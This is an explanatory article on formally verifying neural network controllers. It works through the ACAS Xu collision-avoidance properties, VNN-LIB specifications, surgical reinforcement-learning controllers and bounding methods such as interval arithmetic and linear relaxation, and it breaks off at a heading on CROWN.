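# Formal verification of neural network controllers: safety properties over input regions and the limits of scale

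## What does it mean to verify a neural network controller?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Engineers first applied it to ordinary software and circuit designs, and researchers have since extended it to neural networks, including those that act as controllers. A neural network controller takes in measurements of a physical situation, such as the distance and speed of an approaching aircraft, and outputs an action, such as a left turn. Verifying the controller means determining whether any situation within a stated range would make it output an action that the requirement forbids.

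Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that aviation standards call for a full specification of each piece of software, then evidence that the software does exactly what is specified. This process suits neural networks poorly because the specification of a trained network is normally a set of examples, which doesn't define what the network should do for other inputs. Verification therefore uses partial requirements. An engineer writes down one condition, such as that the network never recommends flying straight on when another aircraft is close ahead, and a program tries to prove it. A network that meets this condition can still behave badly in other ways.

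### Networks and controllers

A feed-forward neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each neuron takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a fixed weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. The neurons in the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, then apply an activation function to the sum. In the networks that matter most here, this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

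ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive sum passes through unchanged and a negative one becomes zero. If x₀ is the list of inputs, hidden layer k computes

xₖ = ReLU(Wₖ xₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

where the matrix Wₖ holds the weights, bₖ holds the biases, and the ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer usually leaves out the ReLU and stops at the weighted sum. There are no loops and there is no memory, so the same input always gives the same output. Training, the automatic procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples, is over by the time verification begins. From then on the weights are constants.

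The ReLUs make the network's function piecewise linear. Its slope is constant wherever no neuron switches between passing its sum and blocking it, and can change where one does. Without the ReLUs, the network would reduce to a single weighted sum, and its largest output over a range of inputs would be easy to find.

A neural network controller is a network whose inputs describe a situation and whose output selects or sets an action. It runs in a loop in which sensors measure the situation, the network computes an output, the machine carries out the corresponding action, and the action changes what the sensors measure next. In the model that Clavière and colleagues use for aircraft, each round takes a second, and each command stays in force until the next replaces it.

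### The running example: ACAS Xu

Most of the literature covers the same controller, ACAS Xu. It is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft, part of a family of systems that advise an aircraft how to avoid another one. The aircraft that carries the system is called the ownship, and the other is the intruder. ACAS Xu issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict (no turn is necessary), weak left or weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second).

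The designers of ACAS Xu computed these advisories instead of writing rules for them by hand. They modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of repeated choices whose results are partly random, then computed a score for every advisory in millions of situations and stored the scores in a lookup table. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the table took up hundreds of gigabytes at first, and still more than 2 GB after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180, to 120 million grid points with five scores each. Certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the designers had a strong reason to fit the system onto old hardware, for which Julian and colleagues considered anything under 120 MB sufficient.

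A single neural network with about 600,000 parameters, trained to approximate the table, needed only 2.4 MB, but computing an advisory with it took 50 times as long as looking one up in the table. Dividing the table among 45 smaller networks, only one of which runs at a time, removed the delay.

Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them determine which network is used: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which falls into one of nine intervals, and the previous advisory, which is one of five. The other five quantities are the inputs to that network.

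| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet |
| θ | direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second |

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that verification researchers use. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers of 50, and about 13,300 weights and biases, which makes it tiny by the standards of modern machine learning. Its five outputs are scores, one for each advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. (In the 2018 paper by Julian and colleagues, the layers are slightly narrower and the system issues the advisory with the highest score.)

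These networks are a prototype. The operational system relies on certified tables, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). The paper also compares five of the 45 networks with the tables, point by point. The networks matched the table at 92 to 99% of points where its advisory was "clear of conflict", but at only 57 to 70% of points where its advisory was a turn.

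Julian and colleagues instead compared the outcomes of simulated encounters, and their final networks did about as well as the table. Over 10 million encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.45 in 10,000 with the networks and 1.47 in 10,000 with the table. Both results can hold, because a weak turn in place of a strong one counts as a mismatch even though the aircraft can still pass each other safely. Part of the mismatch could also come from a change of table rather than from the training, since Boniol and colleagues worked with nearly 90 million points for each previous advisory, far more than the 120 million in total that Julian and colleagues had.

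### Testing and proof

Julian and colleagues themselves write that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in all possible states, and this holds even for ten million simulated encounters. With a table, an engineer could in principle check every entry, because there are finitely many and the system rounds each measured situation to the nearest one. But a network accepts any combination of real numbers within its range, so testing any number of them leaves infinitely many unchecked.

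A very small network is enough to show what can hide between the tests. Take one input x between 0 and 1, three hidden neurons and one output:

y = 100·ReLU(x − 0.34) − 200·ReLU(x − 0.35) + 100·ReLU(x − 0.36)

Suppose the requirement is that y never exceeds 0.5. A tester who tries x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 gets y = 0 every time. But the graph is flat except for a narrow spike between x = 0.34 and 0.36, which reaches y = 1 at x = 0.35, so the requirement fails for every x between 0.345 and 0.355. Even a hundred tests drawn uniformly at random from the range would have about a 37% chance of all missing this interval.

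A proof instead uses the points where the three ReLUs switch, 0.34, 0.35 and 0.36, which cut the range into four pieces. On each piece the output is a straight line, so its largest value lies at one of the two ends. Computing y at five points (0, 0.34, 0.35, 0.36 and 1) therefore gives its maximum over the entire range. The maximum is 1, at x = 0.35, so the network violates the requirement. If the requirement were that y never exceeds 1, the same five values would prove it for every x. A network with five inputs and 300 neurons has far too many pieces to list by hand, and verification methods differ largely in how they organise this listing or avoid it.

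The spike is artificial, but trained networks do have faults of this kind. Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the position of the tip of an industrial robot arm, along one axis, from the angles of its six joints. In all 141 training examples, the tip lay within 0.35 m of the centre. When they held back each example in turn and tested a network trained on the others, the typical error was 0.024 m, which they considered very satisfactory for such a network. Yet their program found joint angles within the permitted range for which the output lay more than 0.55 m from the centre. The tightest limit they could prove was 0.575 m, about 64% wider than the range they wanted. For one set of angles, a simulator of the arm placed the tip at 0.17 m, but the network's output was 0.484 m. The low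 test error was accurate as an average over the examples, but it gave no information about the worst case over the whole range of angles.

### What a verifier can report

The input region is the set of inputs that a requirement covers, usually a box with a lower and an upper bound for each input variable. A property is a claim that if an input lies in the region, the output meets a given condition. An output that breaks the condition is a forbidden output, and an input in the region that produces one is a counterexample. In the small network above, x = 0.35 is a counterexample to the property that y stays at or below 0.5.

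A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and returns one of three results: proved, violated or unknown. Many papers use terms from logic solvers and describe the task as a search for a counterexample. "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) then means that no counterexample exists, so the property holds, while "sat" means that the solver has found one.

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network once on that input, but a claim of proof covers infinitely many inputs and has no such quick test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a rule that follows from this difference. If two competing tools disagree, the one that reports a violation is judged correct if and only if it supplies a valid counterexample. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, while "unknown"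 carries no penalty.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property in the class that it handles. Safety requires soundness, but soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. A complete verifier can also return "unknown" if it reaches its time limit. More time may not help an incomplete verifier, because its method can be too coarse to separate the network's real behaviour from behaviour that the network never shows. An "unknown" result is not evidence that the network is unsafe in either case.

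### How the field began

Pulina and Tacchella believed that nobody had formally verified a network of this sort before them, and *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a survey, also starts its account of the field with their paper. But according to *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), Zakrzewski had already proposed a method for simple networks with one hidden layer. Pulina and Tacchella's robot-arm network had only three hidden neurons, with a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU. Their tool, NeVer, covered the smooth curve with small boxes and passed the resulting approximation to a logic solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that the real network did not reproduce, NeVer made the boxes smaller and tried again. Smaller boxes made the approximation more precise but slowed the solver. On one property, it took 0.13 seconds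 with boxes of the initial size, 30 seconds with boxes a tenth as wide, and about 27 hours with boxes a hundredth as wide.

According to Katz and colleagues, dedicated tools had by 2017 handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Their own algorithm, Reluplex, extends a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities to handle ReLUs directly, and they used it to prove several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 neurons each. Two of the five researchers, Julian and Kochenderfer, had worked on compressing the table. ACAS Xu suited the purpose unusually well because the networks had few inputs, and pilots and engineers could say in plain terms what a sensible advisory would be. ACAS Xu became the standard test. Boniol and colleagues describe its networks as the most widely used reference implementation in the literature, and the 2026 competition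 still included an ACAS Xu benchmark.

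## How is a safety requirement written as a condition on inputs?

To turn a requirement such as "if another aircraft is close ahead, do not advise flying straight on" into something a program can check, an engineer splits it in two. The precondition P defines which inputs the requirement covers, and the postcondition Q defines which outputs are acceptable for those inputs. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, write the result as

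for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(N(x))

where x is the list of inputs, N(x) is the network's output, and the arrow stands for "if … then". The property makes no demand on inputs for which P is false.

Only one thing can make this statement false: an input that satisfies P and whose output violates Q. This is the counterexample that a verifier searches for:

some x: P(x) and not Q(N(x))

Negating the requirement turns a claim about infinitely many inputs into a search for a single solution to a set of constraints. Solvers for such problems existed long before neural network verification. For the small network with the spike, the constraints are 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y > 0.5, and the equation that defines y.

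If an engineer mistypes a bound so that an input's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, no input satisfies P. The property then holds for every network, including a dangerous one, because no counterexample can exist. It is therefore worth confirming that the region contains at least one realistic situation before trusting a proof about it.

### Three ACAS Xu properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks and listed the exact bounds in an appendix. Properties 1, 2 and 3 involve most of the steps needed to write a safety requirement as a condition on inputs.

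Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay within a fixed limit when an intruder is far away and much slower than the ownship. A low score counts in favour of an advisory. The precondition expresses "far away" as ρ ≥ 55,947.691 feet, or about 10.6 miles, and "much slower" as two bounds, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60 feet per second. It does not include the intruder's direction or heading, so they can take any value. The postcondition is that the score is at most 1,500.

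Property 2 has the same input region, but its postcondition is that "clear of conflict" must never have the highest of the five scores, which would make it the worst choice. Property 3 covers an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the ownship. Here "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, because the system would then issue it.

The table shows the three regions as boxes. Where a property does not set a limit on an input, the table uses the limit of that input's full range, which Katz and colleagues state in property 7.

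| Input | Full range | Properties 1 and 2 | Property 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ (feet) | 0 to 60,760 | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| θ (radians) | −π to π | −π to π | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| ψ (radians) | −π to π | −π to π | 3.10 to π |
| v_own (feet per second) | 100 to 1,200 | 1,145 to 1,200 | 980 to 1,200 |
| v_int (feet per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 60 | 960 to 1,200 |

Some regions need more than one box. Property 6 covers distant intruders in any direction except within 0.7 radians of straight ahead, so its region consists of two boxes, one for intruders on the left and one for intruders on the right.

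The precondition also includes the choice of networks, which the table leaves out. Each of the 45 networks handles one combination of previous advisory and time until vertical separation is lost, so the choice of networks determines which situations are checked. Property 1 applies to all 45 networks. Property 2 applies only to the 36 for which the previous advisory was a turn. Property 3 leaves out the three for which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for about a minute or more, presumably because it is reasonable not to turn yet.

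### From "not chosen" to comparisons between scores

Let y₀ be the score for "clear of conflict" and y₁ to y₄ the scores for the four turns. The system does not issue "clear of conflict" if at least one other score is lower:

y₀ > y₁ or y₀ > y₂ or y₀ > y₃ or y₀ > y₄

This is the postcondition of property 3. Its negation, which the verifier needs, replaces every "or" with "and":

y₀ ≤ y₁ and y₀ ≤ y₂ and y₀ ≤ y₃ and y₀ ≤ y₄

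All four comparisons must hold for the same input, so a single search is enough. A property that requires a particular advisory takes more work to verify. Property 5, for example, requires "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. A counterexample is an input for which at least one of the other four advisories beats "strong right", so the verifier must rule out four separate cases. Some verifiers don't accept an "or" directly. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for the CAISAR platform, which passes one specification to several verifiers, explains that CAISAR splits such a formula into simpler queries for the verifier Marabou and then combines the answers.

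The condition must also specify whether a tie passes. The tutorial first expresses property 3 with "greater than or equal to", so a network that gives "clear of conflict" and a turn the same lowest score would pass. The specification file that follows uses the strict version, under which the same network would fail. Exact ties are rare, but a verifier searches for such rare inputs.

Changing the network's sign convention can cause a larger mistake. MathWorks multiplies the last layer of the ACAS Xu networks by −1 in its version of the example, because its software selects the output with the highest score. "Must not be the minimum" then has to become "must not be the maximum". If the original wording is kept, the verifier's result will be correct for the condition as written but won't show whether the network meets the intended requirement.

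### Scaled inputs

The networks do not take feet and radians directly. Before training, the developers shifted and shrank each input so that all five had a similar size:

scaled value = (value − offset) / range

For the distance ρ, CAISAR uses an offset of 19,791.091 feet and a range of 60,261 feet, so the bound in property 1 becomes (55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 0.6. Likewise, an ownship speed of 1,145 feet per second becomes 0.45, and an intruder speed of 60 feet per second becomes −0.45.

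These values explain why the distance bound, 55,947.691 feet, is more precise than a definition of "distant" needs to be. It equals 0.6 in the network's scaled units, which is a natural number to pick when working with scaled inputs. The researchers probably chose the edges of this region in those units and then converted them to feet, so the bound does not reflect a pilot's judgement of where danger begins.

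The scores also have an offset and a range, so the threshold of 1,500 in property 1 becomes about 3.991. Using 1,500 without converting it would set a far looser limit than intended. Properties 2 and 3 need no such conversion because they depend only on the order of the five scores, which the shared scaling leaves unchanged.

### Property 3 as a query

VNN-LIB is the language in which most verifiers accept properties. The network itself is in a separate file, usually in a format called ONNX. In version 2.0 of the language, and without the opening line that states the version, property 3 looks like this:

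```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input  X real [5])
  (declare-output Y real [5]))

; input region, in scaled units
(assert (and (>= X[0] -0.303532) (<= X[0] -0.298552)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] -0.009550) (<= X[1]  0.009550)))
(assert (and (>= X[2]  0.493380) (<= X[2]  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[3]  0.3)      (<= X[3]  0.5)))
(assert (and (>= X[4]  0.3)      (<= X[4]  0.5)))

; "clear of conflict" has the lowest score
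(assert (and (<= Y[0] Y[1]) (<= Y[0] Y[2])
             (<= Y[0] Y[3]) (<= Y[0] Y[4])))
```

The operator comes before the values it compares, so `(<= Y[0] Y[1])` means y₀ ≤ y₁. The five inputs are in the same order as in the table. The shape `[5]` is correct only if the network file takes a plain list of five numbers. The bounds are rounded outwards to six decimals so that the box contains the whole region from the appendix. Rounding inwards would leave a thin strip of that region unchecked. The outward rounding adds less than a tenth of a foot at each end of the distance range.

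The last assertion describes the unsafe outcome. Ladner and colleagues explain that, in the 2026 competition, a specification defines the counterexample, so the property holds if the verifier reports that nothing satisfies the file. Verifiers convert the text into the form their algorithm needs. In VeriVITAL's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, for example, the software reads a query as two lists of input bounds and a set of half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, such as all outputs with y₀ ≤ y₁.

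### Kinds of property

ACAS Xu properties mostly concern which action wins. Other controllers need other conditions on the output, and the table lists the common ones.

| Kind | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output bound | An output stays on one side of a limit | ACAS Xu property 1 |
| Forbidden action | An action is never the network's choice | ACAS Xu property 3 |
| If-then range | For inputs in given ranges, an estimate stays in an expected range | For a normal landing, the estimated braking distance is shorter than the runway |
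| Monotonicity | Raising one input never raises (or never lowers) the output | More wear never increases the estimated remaining life of a part |
| Local robustness | All inputs close to a chosen one lead to the same action | A small sensor error does not change the advisory |

An engineer can often rewrite a required range for an output as a comparison between outputs. In *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Urban uses a toy network with six inputs: weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope. The network estimates a braking distance d, and its two outputs are 2,500 − d and d − 2,500, where 2,500 is the length of the runway. Requiring the first output to exceed the second is the same as requiring d < 2,500.

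Local robustness has the simplest regions, because a single example and a margin define the box. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. They tried five values of δ at each of five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At three points, the advisory stayed the same even for δ = 0.1, the largest value. At the other two, it could change for δ = 0.05 but not for δ = 0.025. Because the same δ applies to distances, angles and speeds, the inputs are presumably scaled, in which case 0.025 corresponds to about 1,500 feet of distance and 9 degrees of angle.

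Every controller that issues more than one advisory must switch between them somewhere, so robustness has to fail for points near a switch, and the failure does not mean that either advisory is wrong. A proof of robustness also does not show that the advisory is correct, because the network can give the same wrong advisory throughout the box.

Monotonicity differs from the other kinds in the table because it compares two runs of the network. A counterexample is therefore a pair of inputs, one with more wear than the other, for which the estimates are in the wrong order. Urban uses the term hypersafety for properties that relate several runs. Global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to give similar outputs, is another example. Katz and colleagues checked it by placing two copies of the network side by side, which doubled the number of ReLUs and removed the restriction to a small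 box. They succeeded only on small networks.

Yang and colleagues also discuss liveness, the requirement that a controller eventually takes a desired action, which involves a sequence of decisions. Requirements over time need a model of the physical system, and Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that most work on ACAS Xu has left them out.

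### What version 2.0 of VNN-LIB adds

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB could not express monotonicity directly, because monotonicity compares two runs and the format assumed a single network with one input and one output. It identified input variables by the prefix X and output variables by the prefix Y. To compare two runs, researchers had to merge two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a verifier could not reuse results from one copy when checking the other, and that the file it checked was no longer the one that would run in the product.

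Version 2.0, which appeared in May 2026, lets a query declare several networks and state how they are related. Suppose a network estimates the remaining life of a part from its wear and its load. The core of a monotonicity query is then:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))

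(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))   ; second part has at least as much wear
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))   ; same load
(assert (<  Y[0] V[0]))   ; yet the network expects it to last longer
```

The `equal-to` line declares that f and g are the same network, so a bound the verifier derives for one copy can help with the other. A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, covers networks with the same structure but different weights. An engineer could use it to check that a network still behaves the same way after it is retrained or its weights are rounded to save memory. A query can also refer to values inside the network and to networks with several inputs or outputs.

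The new version also has a type system, which specifies the kind of number each variable holds. Controllers compute with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, but many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Version 1.0 had no way to specify which was meant in a query. In version 2.0, a type such as `float32` specifies the arithmetic the network actually uses, while `real` explicitly allows the verifier to assume exact arithmetic. Both queries above use `real`, so a proof of either would not show whether rounding could reverse a very close comparison.

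Version 2.0 of the language also has a formal semantics, which defines precisely what each query means. The question is always whether some choice of inputs makes every assertion true. Version 1.0 had no formal semantics or official grammar, and different verifiers accepted slightly different variants of the language. Without an agreed meaning, nobody could prove that a verifier answered the query it was given. Roy and colleagues used Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to check that their definitions are consistent.

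Roy and colleagues cannot fully define a query's meaning on their own, because it depends on the meaning of the network file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to define semantics for part of the format, but by 2026 it had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues therefore list what any network format must supply, such as its number types and the function each network computes, and define VNN-LIB in terms of that list. Their definitions will be complete for ONNX once someone supplies these items for it.

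Ladner and colleagues report quick adoption of version 2.0. All benchmarks in the main track of the 2026 competition had a version 2.0 specification, although tools still fell back on version 1.0 when they met constructs they did not recognise.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

The ACAS Xu networks imitate a table, so engineers can use the table as a reference for what the output should be. Reinforcement learning has no such reference, because the controller acts in a simulator and training adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward for what happens. A controller can have a high average reward and still take dangerous actions, which a property can rule out.

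Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, trained controllers to steer the tip of an endoscope through a simulated colon. They divided each camera image into a four-by-four grid and averaged the brightness in each square, which gave the network 16 inputs between 0 and 1. The network had five outputs, one for each action: up, down, left, right, and no rotation. They chose a coarse grid partly because verification takes a great deal of computation on full images.

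Bright areas in the image usually mean that light is reflecting off a nearby wall, and steering into the wall could perforate it. The researchers wrote four properties, one for each direction. The property for an obstacle above forbids the action "up" when the top row of squares has a brightness between 0.8 and 1 and the remaining squares have a brightness between 0 and 0.6. The researchers did not specify which other action the controller should choose, so that training could still find good strategies.

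The researchers trained 5,000 controllers on the most difficult of four colon models, kept the 300 that reached the end of the colon most often, and checked each one with a verifier. Only three satisfied all four properties, so success in the simulator was a poor guide to whether a controller met the safety requirements, even among the best performers. The researchers used the proofs to select a controller, which is practical when training many candidates takes little compute.

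The regions have gaps, however. A top row with a brightness of 0.7 belongs to neither interval, so none of the properties covers it. They also don't cover a corner, where the top row and the left column are both bright, although a controller that steers up or left there would also hit the wall. A region with four bright squares and twelve dark ones fills 0.2⁴ × 0.6¹², or about 3.5 millionths, of the space of possible inputs. Real images are not spread evenly over that space, so the regions could contain a much larger share of them, but the proofs do not establish how large.

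*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) studies a simulated surgical robot that grasps the fat covering a kidney and pulls it aside to expose a tumour. The network's inputs are the gripper's state and position, the target's position, and the distance between the two positions. Its actions move the instrument by half a millimetre along each axis or leave it still.

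Pore and colleagues began with the general form in which each input lies in an interval and one output must lie in another interval. This did not suit a controller that picks the action with the highest value, because the size of a single value does not determine the choice. They therefore rewrote the postcondition as a comparison between values, as with the ACAS Xu scores. They based the input regions on the anatomy, drawing a safe workspace that kept the arm away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine, and wrote a property for each side of the workspace. For the phase in which the arm approaches the tumour, they left out one side because there was nothing to hit in that direction.

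They also use a violation rate, the fraction of the input region in which the property fails, because a yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a controller that fails at a single point from one that fails almost everywhere. The rate is not in general an upper bound on the probability of a violation, although they describe it as one. If the robot spends most of its time in the small part of the region where the property fails, the probability of a violation will be much higher than the rate. The rate is more useful for comparing controllers on the same region than for estimating risk in an operating theatre.

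### Where input regions come from

The surgical workspace is an example of a region drawn from expert knowledge. Defining a region this way works best when each input has a physical meaning, such as distance or speed. It is much harder for raw camera images, because no simple box of pixel values corresponds to "a wall is close".

Safety requirements can also come from an older controller. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can look for input regions where the lookup table always gives the same advisory and require the network to agree. Property 8 states that if vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either continue with it or switch to "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues found a counterexample where the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. This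 approach gives a clear standard, but if the table contains a mistake, a network that avoids the mistake will fail the property.

A newer approach builds input regions from the unsafe situations that a controller meets during training. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning in Mapless Navigation* (Luca Marzari and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for mobile robots that navigate without a map. A cost signal marks unsafe interactions, such as collisions. The method turns these interactions into properties during training and combines properties that describe similar situations. In the paper's tests, the resulting controllers violated safety less often and earned higher rewards than controllers from earlier safe-training methods. The regions fit the robot's experience better than hand-written ones, but the method produces no property for a danger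 that never arises in training.

### Regions that are too narrow or too wide

All three sources leave open how large to make the region. Property 3 uses a narrow one, which covers about one part in 40 million of each network's input space (the product of the widths in the table divided by the product of the full ranges). An intruder straight ahead at 1,400 or 1,900 feet falls outside it.

The bounds on heading leave a less obvious gap. Two aircraft are on exactly opposite courses when ψ is π or −π, since both values describe the same heading. Property 3 includes headings from 3.10 to π, which covers deviations of up to 2.4 degrees from an opposite course on one side. It omits the same deviations on the other side, where ψ is between −π and −3.10. A pilot would find the two encounters nearly identical, but their headings are at opposite ends of the network's input range, so a proof for one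 does not carry over to the other. A second box covering headings from −π to −3.10 would close the gap.

The region also lies very late in the encounter. At the speeds in property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and close a gap of 1,800 feet in under a second. If they are at the same altitude, a strong turn in that time shifts the ownship sideways by only about 22 feet. The property is a reasonable check that the network does not treat an imminent collision as harmless, but the advisories that matter for avoiding the collision come many seconds earlier, outside this region.

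Property 2 has the opposite problem, because it covers situations in which its author had not anticipated what a reasonable controller would do. It requires only that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, but 35 of the 36 networks violated it. Katz and colleagues report that this was later judged acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they can rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

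This explanation is plausible, but it came after the failures. A verifier can find an input that violates a property, but it cannot determine whether the network or the property is wrong. If engineers relax a property whenever it fails, their properties will end up describing what the controller does rather than what safety requires. Writing down the reason for each bound before running the verifier would make it easier to tell whether a later change fixes an error in the property or only lets the network pass.

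Instead of fixing a bound in advance, one can search for the point where the property stops holding, which Yang and colleagues call a breakpoint. Their program uses binary search. It checks the property at one value of the bound, then moves the bound up or down, halving the remaining range each time. In one of their illustrations, the output should exceed 0 for every positive input. The strictest lower limit that the network meets rises from −5 to −2 after more training, which is closer to the requirement but still short of it. For property 3, a similar search could find how far the distance range extends before the network first issues "clear of conflict". Someone who understands aircraft would still have to judge whether that distance is acceptable.

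### Properties as evidence for certification

According to Katz and colleagues, earlier methods of certifying collision avoidance included testing the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Regulators have considered whether proofs could fill the gaps that such testing leaves. In 2023 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Learning assurance is EASA's name for showing that a system trained on data meets its requirements and can be relied on beyond its training examples.

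ForMuLA's worked example is a network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. It is not a controller, but its properties have the same form. Small changes in the input should not change the estimate by much, and the estimate should not rise as the signs of damage grow. A maintenance engineer can understand both requirements without knowing the network's weights, which makes them suitable as evidence. A proof would cover every input in the region and could replace many tests there.

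The applicant would still have to argue that the regions together cover the situations that matter. The ten ACAS Xu properties are far from covering them. Six of the properties apply to only one network each. Property 7 is the only one whose region is a network's entire input range, and Katz and colleagues could not settle it within their time limit.

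## How can outputs be bounded over a whole input region?

A verifier can cover every input in a region by computing a set that is certain to contain every output the network produces there. The exact set of outputs usually has a complicated shape, so verifiers replace it with a simpler, larger set called an over-approximation. If the larger set contains no forbidden output, the exact set doesn't either, and the property holds.

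If the larger set contains a forbidden output, the check is inconclusive, because the simplification may have added that output. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) express the same rule with a single number in *Fast and Complete*. They write a property as f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the region and compute a lower bound on f over that region. The property holds if the bound is zero or more and remains undecided if the bound is negative.

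### Interval arithmetic

A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is enough to compare the main methods. Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The property, that y ≤ 2.5 throughout the box, is true because y never exceeds 2. When both sums are positive, y is (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one sum is positive, y equals that sum, which is at most 2. When neither is positive, y is 0. The output reaches 2 for every input with x₁ = 1.

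Interval arithmetic computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from the bounds of the previous layer. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. Since the upper bound of 4 is more than 2.5, interval arithmetic does not prove the property here.

All of the loss occurs in the final addition. The intervals for h₁ and h₂ are exact, but h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ = −1, so the two upper bounds being added cannot occur together. An interval bounds a neuron's value but does not record which inputs produce the extremes. In a deep network this loss recurs at every layer, and the intervals can soon become too wide to prove anything.

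### Straight lines around the ReLU

Keeping the inputs in the formula for as long as possible gives more precise bounds. Linear relaxation does this by enclosing each ReLU between a straight line above it and another below.

Suppose the weighted sum z that enters a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it returns 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable. Its graph is flat from the point (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to the point (u, u). Because the graph bends upwards, the straight line between its two ends lies on or above it everywhere. This line is 0 at z = l and rises by u over a distance of u − l, so

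ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

No other straight upper bound can be lower anywhere in the interval, since it would have to pass below one of the two ends.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1:

h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1

Adding these gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The two x₂ terms cancel, so the bound no longer combines x₂ = 1 with x₂ = −1, but it is still above 2.5.

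The remaining looseness comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU. The line is exact at z = −2 and z = 2, and furthest off at z = 0, where it gives 1 instead of 0. For the input (1, 1), the line for h₁ is exact, but the sum entering h₂ is 0, so the line for h₂ is too high by 1. For the input (1, 0), both sums are 1, and both lines give 1.5 instead of 1. The two errors add up to 1 everywhere along the edge x₁ = 1.

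The lines cannot come any lower because each has to hold for the whole interval of its own sum, z₁ or z₂, whatever the other sum is. Together the two intervals form a square that includes the point z₁ = z₂ = 2. No input produces that point, because z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ is at most 2. The pairs that occur fill a diamond with half the area of the square. At the corner (−2, −2) y would be 0, and at the corner (2, 2) it would be 4. Any linear upper bound that holds on the whole square must therefore be at least 3 at (1, 1), which is three quarters of the way from the first corner to the second and is produced by the input (1, 0).

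### CROWN: working backwards from the output

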